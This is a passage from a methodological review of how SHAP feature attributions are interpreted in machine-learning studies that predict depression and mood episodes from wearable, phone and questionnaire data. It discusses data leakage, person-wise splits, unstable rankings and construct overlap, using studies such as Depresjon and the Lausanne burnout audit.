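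Other studies have also linked sleep and activity to later mood episodes. *Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder* describes a study in which variability in total sleep time was strongly associated with later relapse. Ortiz, Halabi and colleagues (2025), in *Day-to-day variability in activity levels detects transitions to depressive symptoms*, found that variability in activity signalled a coming depression earlier than changes in sleep or mood did. Cochran and Vineyard report on a year-long study in which 127 people with bipolar disorder wore smart rings. Activity data gave up to seven days' warning of depression, and sleep data up to four.

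Averaging can still improve predictions because it reduces noise. Most of the methods Feng and colleagues tested did better with aggregated features, and their traditional machine-learning models did much worse with a sequence of daily values than with two-week averages. But a SHAP plot of a model trained on averages can't show whether variability or order mattered.

### Short sleepers and short nights

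A behavioural feature such as sleep can be related to depression in opposite directions between people and within one person. People who usually sleep little may have a higher rate of depression (a between-person difference), while one person may sleep more than usual during a relapse (a within-person difference).

Carla, an invented patient, usually sleeps seven hours but sleeps ten when she is depressed. Suppose researchers pool 900 days from many people, including some with Carla's pattern:

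| Usual sleep | Sleep that night | Days | Depressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 5 hours | 300 | 120 (40%) |
| 7 hours | 7 hours | 300 | 60 (20%) |
| 7 hours | 10 hours | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| 10 hours | 10 hours | 280 | 14 (5%) |

People were depressed on 30 of the 300 training days with ten hours of sleep, so a model that uses only hours slept predicts a 10% risk for Carla on such a day, compared with a base value of 23.3%. Ten hours of sleep therefore gets a SHAP value of −13.3 percentage points and looks protective, although the risk that day for people with her pattern is 80%. The SHAP value is correct for this model, because its prediction for ten-hour days is based mostly on habitual long sleepers, who are rarely depressed.

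Now suppose the researchers add the difference from each person's usual sleep. The new tree first asks whether someone slept at least two hours more than usual. If so, it predicts 80%. Otherwise, it predicts 40%, 20% or 5% for five, seven or ten hours. Interventional SHAP, with all 900 days as background data, explains Carla's prediction like this:

| Feature | SHAP value (percentage points) |
|---|---|
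| Three hours more than usual | +65.0 |
| Ten hours of sleep | −8.3 |
| Total above the base value of 23.3% | +56.7 |

The prediction is now right, but ten hours of sleep still has a negative SHAP value, because the model predicts low risk for people who always sleep that long. A clinician who read only that bar would still think long sleep was protecting Carla.

Real data also suggest that changes in sleep matter more than the absolute number of hours. *Utility of Consumer-Grade Wearable Devices for Inferring Physical and Mental Health Outcomes* (2025), a systematic review of severe mental illness, found no study in which absolute sleep duration was significantly associated with symptom severity, but several studies linked symptoms to changes or irregularities in a person's own sleep. Researchers can examine both kinds of association in one analysis. Lewis, Tilling and colleagues set out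 to do this in *The dynamic interplay between sleep and mood* (2023), using weekly reports from 649 people with bipolar disorder.

### Measuring each person against their own baseline

Wu and colleagues added seven features that measure how much a day's heart rate, activity or sleep differs from the person's own mean. The AUC for depressive symptoms rose from 0.85 to 0.89 for XGBoost, and from 0.77 to 0.87 for logistic regression. Lim and colleagues used Z-scores, which divide the difference from a patient's mean by that patient's standard deviation. A Z-score of 2 therefore marks an unusual day for that patient, however much their habits normally vary.

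A patient's baseline depends on the period used to calculate it. If Carla is depressed for 30% of a study, her mean sleep is 7.9 hours, and an ordinary seven-hour night looks almost an hour too short. A baseline taken only from weeks when she was well would avoid this. Wu and colleagues calculated each mean over the entire study, including weeks after the day the model is assessing. A clinic monitoring a patient doesn't have those later weeks, so it could not calculate these features the same way.

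Measuring against a person's own baseline also removes stable differences between people. If a patient's resting heart rate is always high, the deviation is about zero, and a model that uses only deviations can't treat the high rate as a risk. Researchers can keep the raw value too, but the raw value minus the deviation gives the person's mean. A model may use several such means to recognise individuals, which can inflate its test results if the same people appear in both the training and test data.

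Even when measured against a personal baseline, the same change can mean different things in different patients. Ulrichsen and colleagues suggest that mean sleep may have failed to predict depression because some patients sleep more when depressed and others less. Feng and colleagues used XGBoost to measure the importance of sleep duration for individual students and found that it ranged from 0.08 to 0.39. A pooled model could learn from patients like Carla that extra sleep signals depression, and then miss a relapse in someone who develops insomnia.

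### What the order of events establishes

In *Causal dynamics of sleep, circadian rhythm, and mood symptoms*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2024) tested whether disturbed body clocks come before mood symptoms. They collected more than 40,000 days of data from 139 patients in South Korea, who wore devices that recorded their sleep and used their phones to rate their mood. From the sleep records, they estimated each patient's daily circadian phase, meaning how early or late the body clock is running.

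They analysed the two series with transfer entropy. Cochran and Vineyard explain this as the amount that one signal adds to the prediction of another, beyond what the second signal's own past already predicts:

$$T_{X\to Y} = H(Y_t \mid Y_{\text{past}}) - H(Y_t \mid Y_{\text{past}},\, X_{\text{past}})$$

Y is mood, X is circadian phase, and H is the remaining uncertainty about today's mood. If adding past circadian phase to past mood doesn't reduce that uncertainty, the result is zero. The method therefore accounts for the tendency of depressed patients to stay depressed, whereas a SHAP value from a model without past mood does not.

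Song and colleagues found a link from circadian phase disturbance to later mood symptoms in major depression and bipolar I disorder. Among patients with more than 600 days of data, the link appeared in 66.7% of those with major depression and 85.7% of those with bipolar I. They did not find it in bipolar II disorder, which involves hypomania but not full mania. They also found no such link for disturbances of sleep phase, the timing of sleep, in any group.

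Circadian phase predicted mood when sleep phase did not, even though both came from the same sleep records. Lim and colleagues, who used data from the same Korean cohort, describe how circadian phase can be estimated from such records. They assume a constant 250 lux, roughly the light in an ordinary lit room, whenever the patient is awake and darkness during sleep, then simulate how the body clock responds over many days. Circadian phase therefore summarises a long history of sleep, while sleep phase describes a single night. A SHAP plot that ranks circadian phase above sleep phase is comparing two summaries of the same records, neither of which is a direct measurement of the body clock.

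In the SHAP plots of Lim and colleagues, a circadian phase later than usual raised the predicted risk of depression, and an earlier one raised the predicted risk of mania. The plots showed no clear direction for hypomania, even though the model predicted it well. Lim and colleagues suspect that both early and late phases can accompany hypomania, because about half of the hypomanic episodes also had depressive features.

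Song and colleagues' result does not establish causation, although they call transfer entropy a method of causal inference. A change in circadian phase that comes first and improves the prediction of later mood can be a useful warning, and the later mood symptoms can't have caused it. But an exam period or a new drug could disturb the body clock first and mood a week later, without one disturbance causing the other. An episode may also begin before the patient's ratings reveal it, and a wearable device that records small changes every night may simply detect it sooner than a mood scale does.

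*Interoceptive-autonomic pathways in mood state transitions in bipolar disorder* (2026) reviews a study that linked daily activity patterns to relapse over the following 12 months. It likewise treats the link as relevant to prognosis but not as proof of a causal pathway.

A randomised trial can test whether changing the rhythm helps. Psychiatric News' *Stabilizing Circadian Rhythms Reduces Recurrence of Mood Episodes* (2026) describes one by Yeom and colleagues in 93 adults with major depression or bipolar disorder who were well at the start. For 12 months, participants used either an app that gave feedback on stabilising their daily rhythms or a sham app with unrelated feedback. People with the sham app were 3.4 times as likely to have another mood episode. Because the trial tested feedback based on steps, heart rate, light and sleep timing together, it can't show which of these made the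 difference.

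## How far can attributions from a small sample be trusted?

Studies that use phones and watches often report thousands of days of data from a few dozen people. One person's days tend to resemble each other, so they add far less information than the same number of days from different people. A SHAP ranking from such a study can look precise but depend heavily on who happened to take part.

### Why people and episodes count for more than rows

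Statisticians describe this loss with the effective sample size, the number of independent records that would estimate an average equally well:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

N is the number of rows, m is the number of rows per person, and ρ measures how alike one person's rows are, with 0 meaning no more alike than rows from different people and 1 meaning identical.

Suppose 55 people wear an activity watch for an average of 12.6 days, which gives 693 rows. If ρ is 0.5 for daily activity, the effective sample size is about 102. If everyone wore the watch for 100 days, the number of rows would rise to 5,500, but the effective sample size would rise only to about 109. For age, or for a diagnosis that stays the same throughout the study, ρ is 1 and the effective sample size is 55 however long the study lasts.

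Long recordings are more useful for studying changes within a person, but the number of episodes limits what they can show. The 10,587 days that Ulrichsen and colleagues analysed included the lead-up to only about 26 depressive episodes. Any ranking of early warning signs from those data would be based on about 26 episodes, and on fewer people if some patients relapsed more than once.

### Keeping each person on one side of the split

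A record-wise split assigns each row to the training or test data at random, so a patient's data from Monday may be used for training and her data from Tuesday for testing. A person-wise split keeps all of her rows together. If her label never changes, a record-wise split lets a model predict her test rows correctly by matching them to her training rows, without learning anything about depression that applies to other people.

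*Subject-Wise Depression Screening from Eight-Channel Resting-State EEG Using Asymmetry-Aware Spectral Features* points out that one person's EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, is often very stable, so a model trained and tested on different segments of the same recording may recognise the person instead of the depression. *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* examined 63 studies that tried to identify clinical disorders and found only 17 that clearly avoided using the same person's data for both training and testing.

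Behavioural data can identify people too. In *Digital Phenotyping for Adolescent Mental Health*, Kadirvelu, Bellido Bel and colleagues trained a neural network on phone data to place two days from the same adolescent closer together than two days from different adolescents. They did this to filter out daily noise. In a plot of ten test users, each person's days formed tighter clusters after this training. The researchers tested their predictions person-wise, so the network couldn't benefit from recognising anyone, as it could have with a record-wise split.

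A SHAP plot can't reveal this problem, because features that identify people correctly get large values if the model relies on them.

### The Depresjon dataset

Depresjon is a public dataset of wrist movement. In *Applying machine learning in motor activity time series*, Jakobsen, Garcia-Ceja and colleagues (2020) analysed 291 days of these recordings from 23 patients with unipolar or bipolar depression and 402 days from 32 healthy controls. According to *Seasonality in mood disorders*, the controls were 23 hospital employees, 5 students and 4 primary care patients. Most worked shifts at the hospital, so a model could separate the groups partly by their working hours.

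*Explainable AI for Depression Detection and Severity Classification From Activity Data* used the same dataset in 2025. The researchers merged its files into 1,440 data points and summarised the movement signal with features such as mean activity, autocorrelation (how closely the signal resembles itself after a delay) and mean spectral power (the average strength of its fast and slow rhythms). They also included age and gender. XGBoost did best of five algorithms, with an accuracy of 84.94%. Mean spectral power ranked highest in its SHAP results, followed by mean activity and age.

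The researchers don't define a data point. It is probably not one day of one person's data, because Jakobsen and colleagues counted only 693 such days. (There are 1,440 minutes in a day, which may be a coincidence.)

They don't say whether they kept each participant's records on one side of the split, either. For their significance tests, they describe a "stratified" cross-validation, which keeps the proportion of depressed records the same in every part but doesn't keep each person's records together. The P values for XGBoost's advantage over another algorithm were as low as 1.7 × 10⁻²⁰, but they come from 30 overlapping tests on the same 55 people, so they are little evidence of which algorithm would perform better on 55 others.

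### Did the oversampling come first?

The researchers balanced the groups with ADASYN. Like SMOTE, it interpolates between real records, but it creates more artificial ones where the smaller group is hard to tell from the larger one. In the methods section, the researchers describe this step before feature extraction and model training, and do not say whether they limited it to the training data.

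The results suggest that the researchers balanced the records before setting some aside for testing. XGBoost found 87.45% of the depressed records, and 83.40% of the records it labelled depressed were depressed. If a share p of the test records were depressed, the missed cases made up 0.126p of the test records and the false alarms 0.174p. These must add up to XGBoost's error rate of 15.06%, so p is about 50%. The results for the other four algorithms also imply a share of about 50%. Yet the researchers describe the original data as imbalanced, and patients contributed only 42% of the days that Jakobsen and colleagues counted.

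If researchers oversampled before splitting the data, the test data would include artificial records built from training records, as probably happened in the study by Xia and colleagues. Splitting the data by person after oversampling might not solve this, because an artificial record can combine data from two people.

Oversampling can also distort the SHAP values of age and gender. Depresjon codes gender as 1 or 2, so interpolating between a woman and a man could produce a value such as 1.4, which no real participant has. Only the smaller group gets artificial records, so the trees could learn to predict depression from such values. If the test data also contain artificial records, this rule looks accurate, and SHAP attributes its predictions to gender. The published details don't show whether this happened.

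### How age can identify a participant

As *Comparison of Night, Day and 24 h Motor Activity Data* describes, Depresjon stores age in a separate file with information about each participant. Adding age to the movement data therefore gives all of one person's rows the same value. The patients were 42.8 years old on average and the controls 38.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.17). Age's high ranking is therefore surprising, unless the model used age to help identify participants.

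A rough calculation shows how much this could help. Suppose the 55 participants fall into 20 combinations of age group and gender, with two or three people in each, and that neither feature is related to depression. A model given only these two features can predict the more common diagnosis in each combination. It would be right about 75% of the time with a record-wise split, because each person's own training rows help determine the prediction, and about 50% of the time with a person-wise split.

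If only two or three participants share an age group and gender, the model could use movement features to help tell them apart. For a new patient, the SHAP value of age would then partly reflect whether the participants of that age happened to be patients or hospital staff.

The researchers also trained models to distinguish three severity levels: normal, mild and moderate. The accuracies fit the suspicion that some models recognised people:

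| Algorithm | Depressed or not | Three severity levels |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| Support vector machine | 77.9% | 53.2% |
| Random forest | 83.0% | 82.9% |
| Neural network | 83.7% | 83.5% |
| XGBoost | 84.9% | 85.9% |

Three levels of severity should be harder to predict than a two-way diagnosis, but only the two weakest algorithms did much worse. The other three did about as well as before. Models that recognise individuals would be expected to show this pattern, because knowing who someone is reveals their severity as easily as their diagnosis. The pattern doesn't prove that the models did this, since the more flexible ones may have found complex relationships between movement and severity that the weaker ones missed. On the three-level task, age rose to second in XGBoost's SHAP ranking, behind autocorrelation.

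Earlier person-wise tests on Depresjon gave much lower results. The 2025 researchers cite a neural network by Frogner and colleagues. It was trained on all participants but one and tested on the person left out, and this was repeated for everyone. Its F1 score, which combines the share of cases found with the share of positive predictions that were correct, was 70% for depression and 30% for three severity levels. XGBoost's F1 scores in the 2025 study were 85% for depression and 86% for severity. The studies also used different algorithms, features and severity cut-offs, so the way they split the data may not explain the whole gap.

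Jakobsen and colleagues also left out one person at a time. In their first run, which included all 55 people, their models classified between 62% and 73% of them correctly. (The 84% in their abstract comes from a later run.) The best model classified 40 people correctly, two more than the best random forest, and its 73% accuracy has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60% to 83%.

The direction of the top feature's effect is also puzzling. In the 2025 plots, higher mean spectral power pushed predictions towards depression. But mean spectral power is roughly proportional to the variance of the signal, and Jakobsen and colleagues found that activity varied less in patients than in controls, with standard deviations of 301 and 405. Unless the 2025 researchers rescaled each person's recording, the patients should have had lower spectral power. The model may have combined spectral power with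 closely related features, such as the standard deviation itself, in a way that reversed its apparent effect. A clinician shouldn't take the plot as evidence that depressed people have stronger activity rhythms.

### A test on unseen adolescents

Kadirvelu and colleagues collected two weeks of data from 103 pupils at three London schools, 67 of whom provided both self-reports and phone sensor data. They left out one pupil at a time and calculated SHAP values for that pupil, so the values explain predictions for people the model had not seen. Their main model, a neural network, did slightly better than boosted trees.

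They then tested the method on 45 other adolescents. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, for which 0.50 is chance:

| Outcome | One pupil left out at a time | 45 new adolescents |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of emotional and behavioural difficulties | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Insomnia | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Eating disorder risk | 0.70 | 0.63 |

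The results got worse for three of the four outcomes, most of all for suicidal thoughts. The second test was also easier than a test at entirely new schools would have been. The researchers recruited 90 adolescents from five more schools, added a random half to the training data and tested the model on the other half, so the model had probably already trained on students from the same schools as the 45 it was tested on.

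Location features were among the top SHAP predictors of emotional and behavioural difficulties. In the original group, a pupil's average latitude correlated with these difficulties at 0.38 and with suicidal thoughts at 0.44. Latitude probably stands in for a pupil's school or neighbourhood, and splitting the data by pupil doesn't stop a model from learning that one school has more pupils at risk. Testing the model on schools that contributed no training data would show whether the location features are useful elsewhere.

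The published uncertainty also understates how uncertain the model's accuracy is for new people. Kadirvelu and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 0.71 with a standard deviation of 0.03, but this standard deviation describes the variation between ten repetitions with the same pupils. The model correctly classified 15 of the 21 high-risk pupils and 33 of the 46 others. With so few pupils, the standard error due to which pupils happened to take part is about 0.06, twice the reported figure.

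### Five reasons a ranking can change

A SHAP ranking could come out differently for several reasons, and repeating the analysis measures only the ones that the researchers allow to vary:

| What changes | Does the model change? | How to measure the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Which people took part | Yes | Resample people and retrain |
| Which participants are in the training data | Yes | Repeat the person-wise split and retrain |
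| Random seed | Yes | Retrain on the same data with other seeds |
| Choice among equally accurate models | Yes | Compare algorithms and settings |
| Background data | No | Draw other reference people and recalculate |

How the data are split into training and test sets can change the attributions, even when every model predicts perfectly. Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, trained XGBoost to distinguish two types of leukaemia from 7,129 gene measurements in 72 samples. The models trained on three different splits all had perfect test results, but their top three genes differed substantially.

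The random seed affects boosted trees if the software uses a random subset of rows or features for each tree. Caraker and colleagues showed that changing the seed alone can reverse the ranking of two correlated features that are equally informative.

In the 2025 Depresjon study, XGBoost and the neural network were similarly accurate but had different SHAP attributions. Spectral power ranked first for depression in both models. The remaining attribution was spread over about ten features in XGBoost, but nearly all of it went to three in the neural network: the times daily activity began and ended, and kurtosis, a measure of how extreme the highest and lowest values are. On the three-level task, the time activity ended was one of the neural network's top two features but contributed almost nothing in XGBoost.

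*Explainable AI for Depression Detection and Severity Classification From Activity Data* presents these differences as complementary insights. A clinician could equally conclude that the data don't show which features matter after the first. The explanation method may also account for some of the differences, because the researchers used an approximate version of SHAP for the neural network.

If researchers draw 100 background rows from a dataset with many rows per person, a few people with long recordings may dominate the reference group. Drawing people first and then one row from each would avoid this.

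### How often would two features swap places?

Suppose sleep has a true mean absolute SHAP value of 0.30 and activity has 0.25. Each study estimates both with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.10. The sleep estimate exceeds the activity estimate by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10 × √2, or about 0.14. Activity would therefore rank above sleep in about 36% of samples, and two teams that each ran the study once on separate samples would disagree about the order about 46% of the time.

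To reduce the 36% to 5%, the standard deviation of each error would have to fall to about 0.021. If errors are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of people, this takes about 22 times as many people, or around 1,200 instead of 55. *Passive Screening for Depressive Symptoms Using Daily Wrist Actigraphy and Deep Learning* used data from a study on that scale, which recruited 2,087 adults to wear a movement sensor for a week.

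The LightGBM pilot in *Detection of Depressive Symptoms in College Students Using Multimodal Passive Sensing Data* had 28 students, 355 weekly questionnaires and 104 features. Some of the students had received a phone-based programme to prevent loneliness, so the researchers trained one model for them, one for the control group and one for everyone. These were the five highest-ranked features in each:

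| Control group | Programme group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken to fall asleep | Length of outgoing calls | Breathing rate during sleep |
| Average heart rate | Length of incoming calls | Missed calls |
| Missed calls | Activity level on waking | Minutes at rest |
| Heart rate variability during sleep | Messages sent | Time not wearing the devices |
| Minutes of medium activity | Another measure of heart rate variability | Notifications from "lifestyle" apps |

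The top five features for the control group and the programme group have none in common. The researchers suggest that the programme changed how these features relate to depression. That is possible, but two lists of five drawn at random from 104 features would also have nothing in common 78% of the time. The two models also classified only 32 of 50 and 37 of 52 test questionnaires correctly. A better test would be to divide the 28 students into two groups at random many times and retrain the models each time. If the rankings differed as much between the random groups, there would be no reason to attribute the original difference to the programme.

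Breathing rate ranks first across all students but isn't in the top five for either group. The researchers used a 70/30 split and don't say they kept each student's questionnaires on the same side of it. A person's breathing rate during sleep usually varies little from night to night, so the model could have used it to identify individual students, much as it could have used age in Depresjon. The researchers also filled gaps with the last available value, which could put copies of one measurement in both the training and test data. They avoided leakage from oversampling by applying SMOTE only to the training data.

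### RoSHAP: retraining the model many times

Xiang and colleagues measure instability with the bootstrap, which imitates repeat studies by resampling the data. They draw as many records as the dataset contains but allow repeats, so each sample includes about 63% of the original records. They train a model on the sample, calculate SHAP values for the records left out, and add up the absolute values for each feature. Repeating this many times shows how much each feature's total varies.

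Their RoSHAP score combines the results:

$$\text{RoSHAP}_j = (1 - P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j}$$

P₀ is the share of runs in which feature j gets no credit, m is the median of its non-zero totals, and s is the standard deviation of its totals. Suppose sleep has a median of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10, while activity has 0.25 and 0.05, and both get some credit in every run. Sleep scores 0.90 and activity scores 1.25, so activity ranks first because its totals vary less between runs, even though its median is lower. The score therefore does not estimate which feature has the larger effect on predictions.

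In a simulation with 600 records and 1,000 features, only ten features carried information. RoSHAP ranked eight of them in the top 12, whether it used 1,000 runs or ten. An ordinary SHAP ranking from one split had five in the top 12 according to the study's table, or four according to its text, and it gave zero attribution to the feature with the strongest signal. The comparison included only one ordinary SHAP run, and another split might have produced a better or worse ranking.

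Xiang and colleagues resample individual records. This would not work for sensing data, because if each participant contributed a dozen days, nearly everyone would have some days in the training data and others among the records left out. Researchers would have to resample whole people. Even then, the bootstrap can only reuse the people they recruited, so if none of them sleeps longer when depressed, no resample will include such a patient. Xiang and colleagues also leave the randomness of the model to future work, so their intervals don't cover the choice between XGBoost and a neural network.

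### A confidence interval for mean absolute SHAP

*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) estimates the mean absolute SHAP value that researchers would get if they knew the true average outcome for every combination of features and explained that instead of a fitted model. Its interval therefore describes how features relate to the outcome in the population.

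Errors in a trained model bias the average of its absolute SHAP values. These errors usually shrink too slowly as the sample grows for an ordinary confidence interval to be valid. Whitehouse and colleagues add correction terms to cancel the main part of this bias. One of the terms uses the differences between actual and predicted outcomes.

Absolute values cause another difficulty because their graph has a sharp corner at zero, where the usual theory breaks down. Many people may have a SHAP value of exactly zero, so the corner can't be ignored. The researchers replace |φ|, the absolute SHAP value, with the smooth function |φ| × tanh(β|φ|). The two become almost identical as β grows, so they increase β with the sample size at a carefully chosen rate. They prove that in large samples the resulting estimate θ̂ has approximately normal errors, which gives the 95% interval

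$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt n}$$

where σ̂ is the estimated standard deviation of one record's contribution to the error and n is the number of independent records.

The interval can be too narrow if n counts repeated measurements from the same people. The 693 days in Depresjon come from 55 people, so setting n to 693 could make the interval up to 3.5 times too narrow. The proof also assumes that any mix of two people's features could occur in a real person, which is often untrue of behavioural features.

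The interval describes an average over the population, so it doesn't give a margin of error for one bar in Anna's waterfall plot. Whitehouse and colleagues cite a separate method for the SHAP value at a single point, but that method's precision improves more slowly as the sample grows.

Neither method corrects for a biased sample or a faulty analysis. If researchers oversample before splitting the data, every bootstrap run can repeat the mistake. Every resample of Depresjon would draw its controls from the same 32 people, most of them hospital employees, so an attribution with a narrow interval could still partly reflect who works at a hospital.

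## Can a feature rank first because it restates the diagnosis?

Construct overlap occurs when a predictor and an outcome partly measure the same thing. For example, a model might predict patients' total scores on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire using features that include a separate question about how badly they sleep. One of the nine PHQ-9 items also asks about sleep. Patients who report bad sleep on one question will usually report it on the other, so sleep will help predict the total score even if it has nothing to do with the other eight symptoms.

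If the nine items varied equally and were unrelated to each other, each would still have a correlation of 1/√9, or 0.33, with the total. When a cut-off on the total sets a patient's label, the overlapping sleep item can decide it. A patient with 8 points from the other items reaches a cut-off of 10 if she scores 2 or 3 for sleep, but not if she scores 0 or 1. The SHAP value of sleep would describe the model correctly, but sleep might rank high only because the questionnaire asks about it.

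In this simple case, researchers can remove the sleep item from the outcome and retrain the model. Xia and colleagues studied older Chinese adults using the CES-D-10, which has an item about restless sleep. The same check would show how much sleep's fourth place in their ranking depends on that item.

### How overlap differs from leakage and comorbidity

Hagmann and Riezler (2021), in *False perfection in machine prediction*, describe the most extreme form of overlap. Doctors define sepsis partly by a score with fixed thresholds for measurements such as heart rate and urine output. A model given those measurements can reconstruct the definition and predict sepsis almost perfectly without learning anything new about it. In their experiments on the liver and kidney parts of the score, the contribution of every other measurement fell to zero. Psychological questionnaires rarely overlap so completely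 with a diagnosis, so the resulting model looks good but not suspiciously perfect.

Leakage of later information is different from overlap between a feature and the diagnosis. Leakage occurs when a model uses information the clinician would not have had at the time, such as a prescription written after the diagnosis. Checking the dates reveals leakage but not overlap, because a patient can answer the questionnaire that supplies the features and the one that defines the diagnosis in one sitting. Splitting the data by person, so that no one appears in both the training and test sets, doesn't remove overlap either, because every new patient answers the same questions.

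*Development of a Recommendation Engine to University Student Mental Health Support* (2025) includes items from the GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire, among the features it uses to predict a positive GAD-7 result. There is no leakage, because the predicted result comes from a later date. Two GAD-7 items were among the top five features, which mainly shows that anxious students tend to stay anxious.

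Anxiety and depression are often comorbid, meaning that a person has both at once. *Anxiety and depression as bidirectional risk factors for one another* reviewed 66 longitudinal studies of 88,336 people to examine how each predicts the other. If anxiety makes later depression more likely, a model should use it. But a high correlation between an anxiety scale and a depression scale can come from comorbidity, similar questions, or both.

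The trait version of the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory (STAI-T), which is meant to measure how prone someone is to anxiety, shows how hard it is to separate anxiety from depression. According to *What Lies Beneath Trait-Anxiety*, 13 of its 20 items, including "I feel like a failure", belong to a depression factor and only seven to an anxiety factor. A factor is a group of items that a person tends to answer similarly. People with depressive disorders also score higher on the STAI-T, on average, than people with anxiety disorders.

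### A burnout model that ranked anxiety first

In *Auditing Construct Overlap in Explainable Machine Learning*, Dehghan and Ashrafi (2026) tested how much such overlap can affect a SHAP ranking, using survey answers from 886 medical students at the University of Lausanne. Their outcome combined three burnout subscales with the CES-D, a depression scale. One of the 12 features, trait anxiety (measured with the STAI-T), had a correlation of 0.72 with the CES-D.

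To build the outcome, they divided each of the four scores by its maximum, reversed the burnout subscale on which high scores are good, and doubled any score above the 75th percentile of the training data. If k scores were doubled, the outcome is

$$\text{Outcome} = \frac{100}{4+k}\sum_{j=1}^{4} s_j^{*}$$

where s* is a score after any doubling. A student with 0.5 for depression, doubled to 1.0, and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for burnout would get 100/5 × 2.0 = 40 points out of 100.

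The model was an elastic net, a type of linear regression, trained on 708 students and tested on the other 178. It explained 41.4% of the variation in the outcome (R² = 0.414). Trait anxiety had a mean absolute SHAP value about ten times that of satisfaction with one's health, which ranked second.

They also trained a version with seven features and applied it, without retraining, to three waves of a study of Lausanne medical students (2,580 records) and to 701 students from other faculties. R² ranged from 0.388 to 0.493. The range in their abstract, 0.41 to 0.49, omits the lowest result. Trait anxiety ranked first and health satisfaction second in all five evaluation sets, including the original test students.

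### Residualization, step by step

Residualization removes from one variable whatever a regression can predict from another. Dehghan and Ashrafi applied it to trait anxiety as follows:

1. In the training data, they fitted a straight line that predicts a student's anxiety score A from the depression score D.
2. They subtracted the predicted score from the actual one, which leaves the residual A* = A − (a + bD). Here a and b are the intercept and slope of the line.
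3. They used the same a and b to calculate residuals for the test students.
4. They replaced A with A*, retrained the model and recalculated the SHAP values.

If both scores are measured in standard deviations from the average, a is 0 and b equals the correlation, 0.72. A student who scores 1.5 above average on anxiety and 2.0 above on depression has a predicted anxiety score of 1.44 (0.72 × 2.0), so her residual is only 0.06. A student with the same anxiety score but average depression has a residual of 1.5. Across all students, the variance of the residuals is 48% of the variance in anxiety scores (1 − 0.72²).

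In a second experiment, they left the depression scale out of the outcome and residualized each burnout subscale against it. The table also includes a simpler check, in which they only left the depression scale out:

| Outcome | Trait anxiety feature | R² | Rank of trait anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnout and depression | Original | 0.414 | 1 |
| Burnout only | Original | 0.303 | 1 |
| Burnout and depression | Depression regressed out | 0.156 | 6 |
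| Burnout with depression regressed out | Original | 0.016 | Not reported |

Trait anxiety still ranked first when the researchers left the depression scale out of the outcome, so its rank didn't depend only on that scale. But burnout scores also rise with depression scores. Once the researchers removed that connection, the 12 features explained less than 2% of the remaining variation, so the model could predict almost nothing about burnout beyond what it shares with depression.

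### Why the ranking repeated in every cohort

This ranking had little chance to change across cohorts, so its consistency is weaker evidence than agreement across cohorts usually is. The model was linear and kept the same coefficients in all five sets, so the order could change only if some features varied much more or less among the new students. Those students' burnout and depression scores did not affect the ranking.

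Their scores did affect R², which did not fall much. But every group answered the same questionnaires, so any overlap between the questions was present in every group. A model that predicts height in centimetres from height in inches would also work in every country. The groups also all came from one university, and the three medical waves from a single student body.

Retraining the model in each cohort would let the coefficients change, but the questionnaires would still overlap. A stronger test would replace one of them, for example by using a clinician's interview to measure depression. Dehghan and Ashrafi call for tests at other institutions with different instruments.

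### Removing real illness along with the overlap

Dehghan and Ashrafi describe the ranking as largely an artefact, but they accept that the correlation of 0.72 reflects genuine comorbidity. Residualization can't distinguish overlapping questions from comorbidity. One group of students might take an anxiety scale that includes depression questions, while another takes scales with no overlap but has an illness that causes both kinds of symptom. If the correlations between all the scores are the same in both groups, linear residualization lowers R² by the same amount. The audit therefore shows that the model depends on what anxiety and depression scores share, but not why they share it.

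It is also unclear what a residual measures. Hoyle, Lynam and colleagues (2023), in *The Questionable Practice of Partialing to Refine Scores*, advise against partialing in nearly all cases and recommend measuring the constructs separately from the start. *Perils of Partialing* (2026) describes a test in which psychology researchers tried to predict how residualized scores would relate to personality traits and did poorly overall. The variables tested included anxiety and depression. The feature that ranked sixth in the Lausanne audit is therefore not simply "pure anxiety".

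Whatever explains the ranking, the model is too imprecise to use for individual students. Dehghan and Ashrafi used the model's errors on 89 test students to choose a margin meant to cover 90% of new cases, then applied it to the predictions for the other 89. The intervals were 35.4 points wide on the 100-point scale, so a prediction of 40 would have a range of about 22 to 58. If scores were normally distributed, predicting the group average for every student would give a 90% range about 48 points wide. The model's intervals contained only 84.3% of the actual scores, a shortfall the researchers consider compatible with chance in such a small sample.

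### What carries over to tree ensembles

The overlap comes from the questionnaires, so a tree ensemble trained on the same Lausanne data could also rely on trait anxiety. *Predicting Depressive Symptoms From Cross‐Sectional and Longitudinal Data Using XGBoost–SHAP* (2026) used a tree ensemble, and its top feature for depressive symptoms was the similar trait of neuroticism, a tendency towards negative emotions, followed by academic stress. The Lausanne audit can't show how far R² or the rank of trait anxiety would fall in a tree ensemble trained on the Lausanne data.

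In *Machine learning-based identification of anxiety symptoms in Chinese community-dwelling older adults*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a boosted-tree model to identify which of 5,331 older adults in Shenzhen had a GAD-7 score of 5 or more, and tried leaving features out of the model. The PHQ-9 depression score ranked first, followed by scores for insomnia and loneliness.

| Features left out | AUC |
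|---|---|
| None | 0.900 |
| Depression | 0.867 |
| Depression and insomnia | 0.859 |
| Depression, insomnia and loneliness | 0.839 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the remaining features capture something about anxiety beyond general distress. But the AUC would also stay high if those features reflected the same distress. The researchers acknowledge that collecting all the answers by self-report at one time may have inflated the associations.

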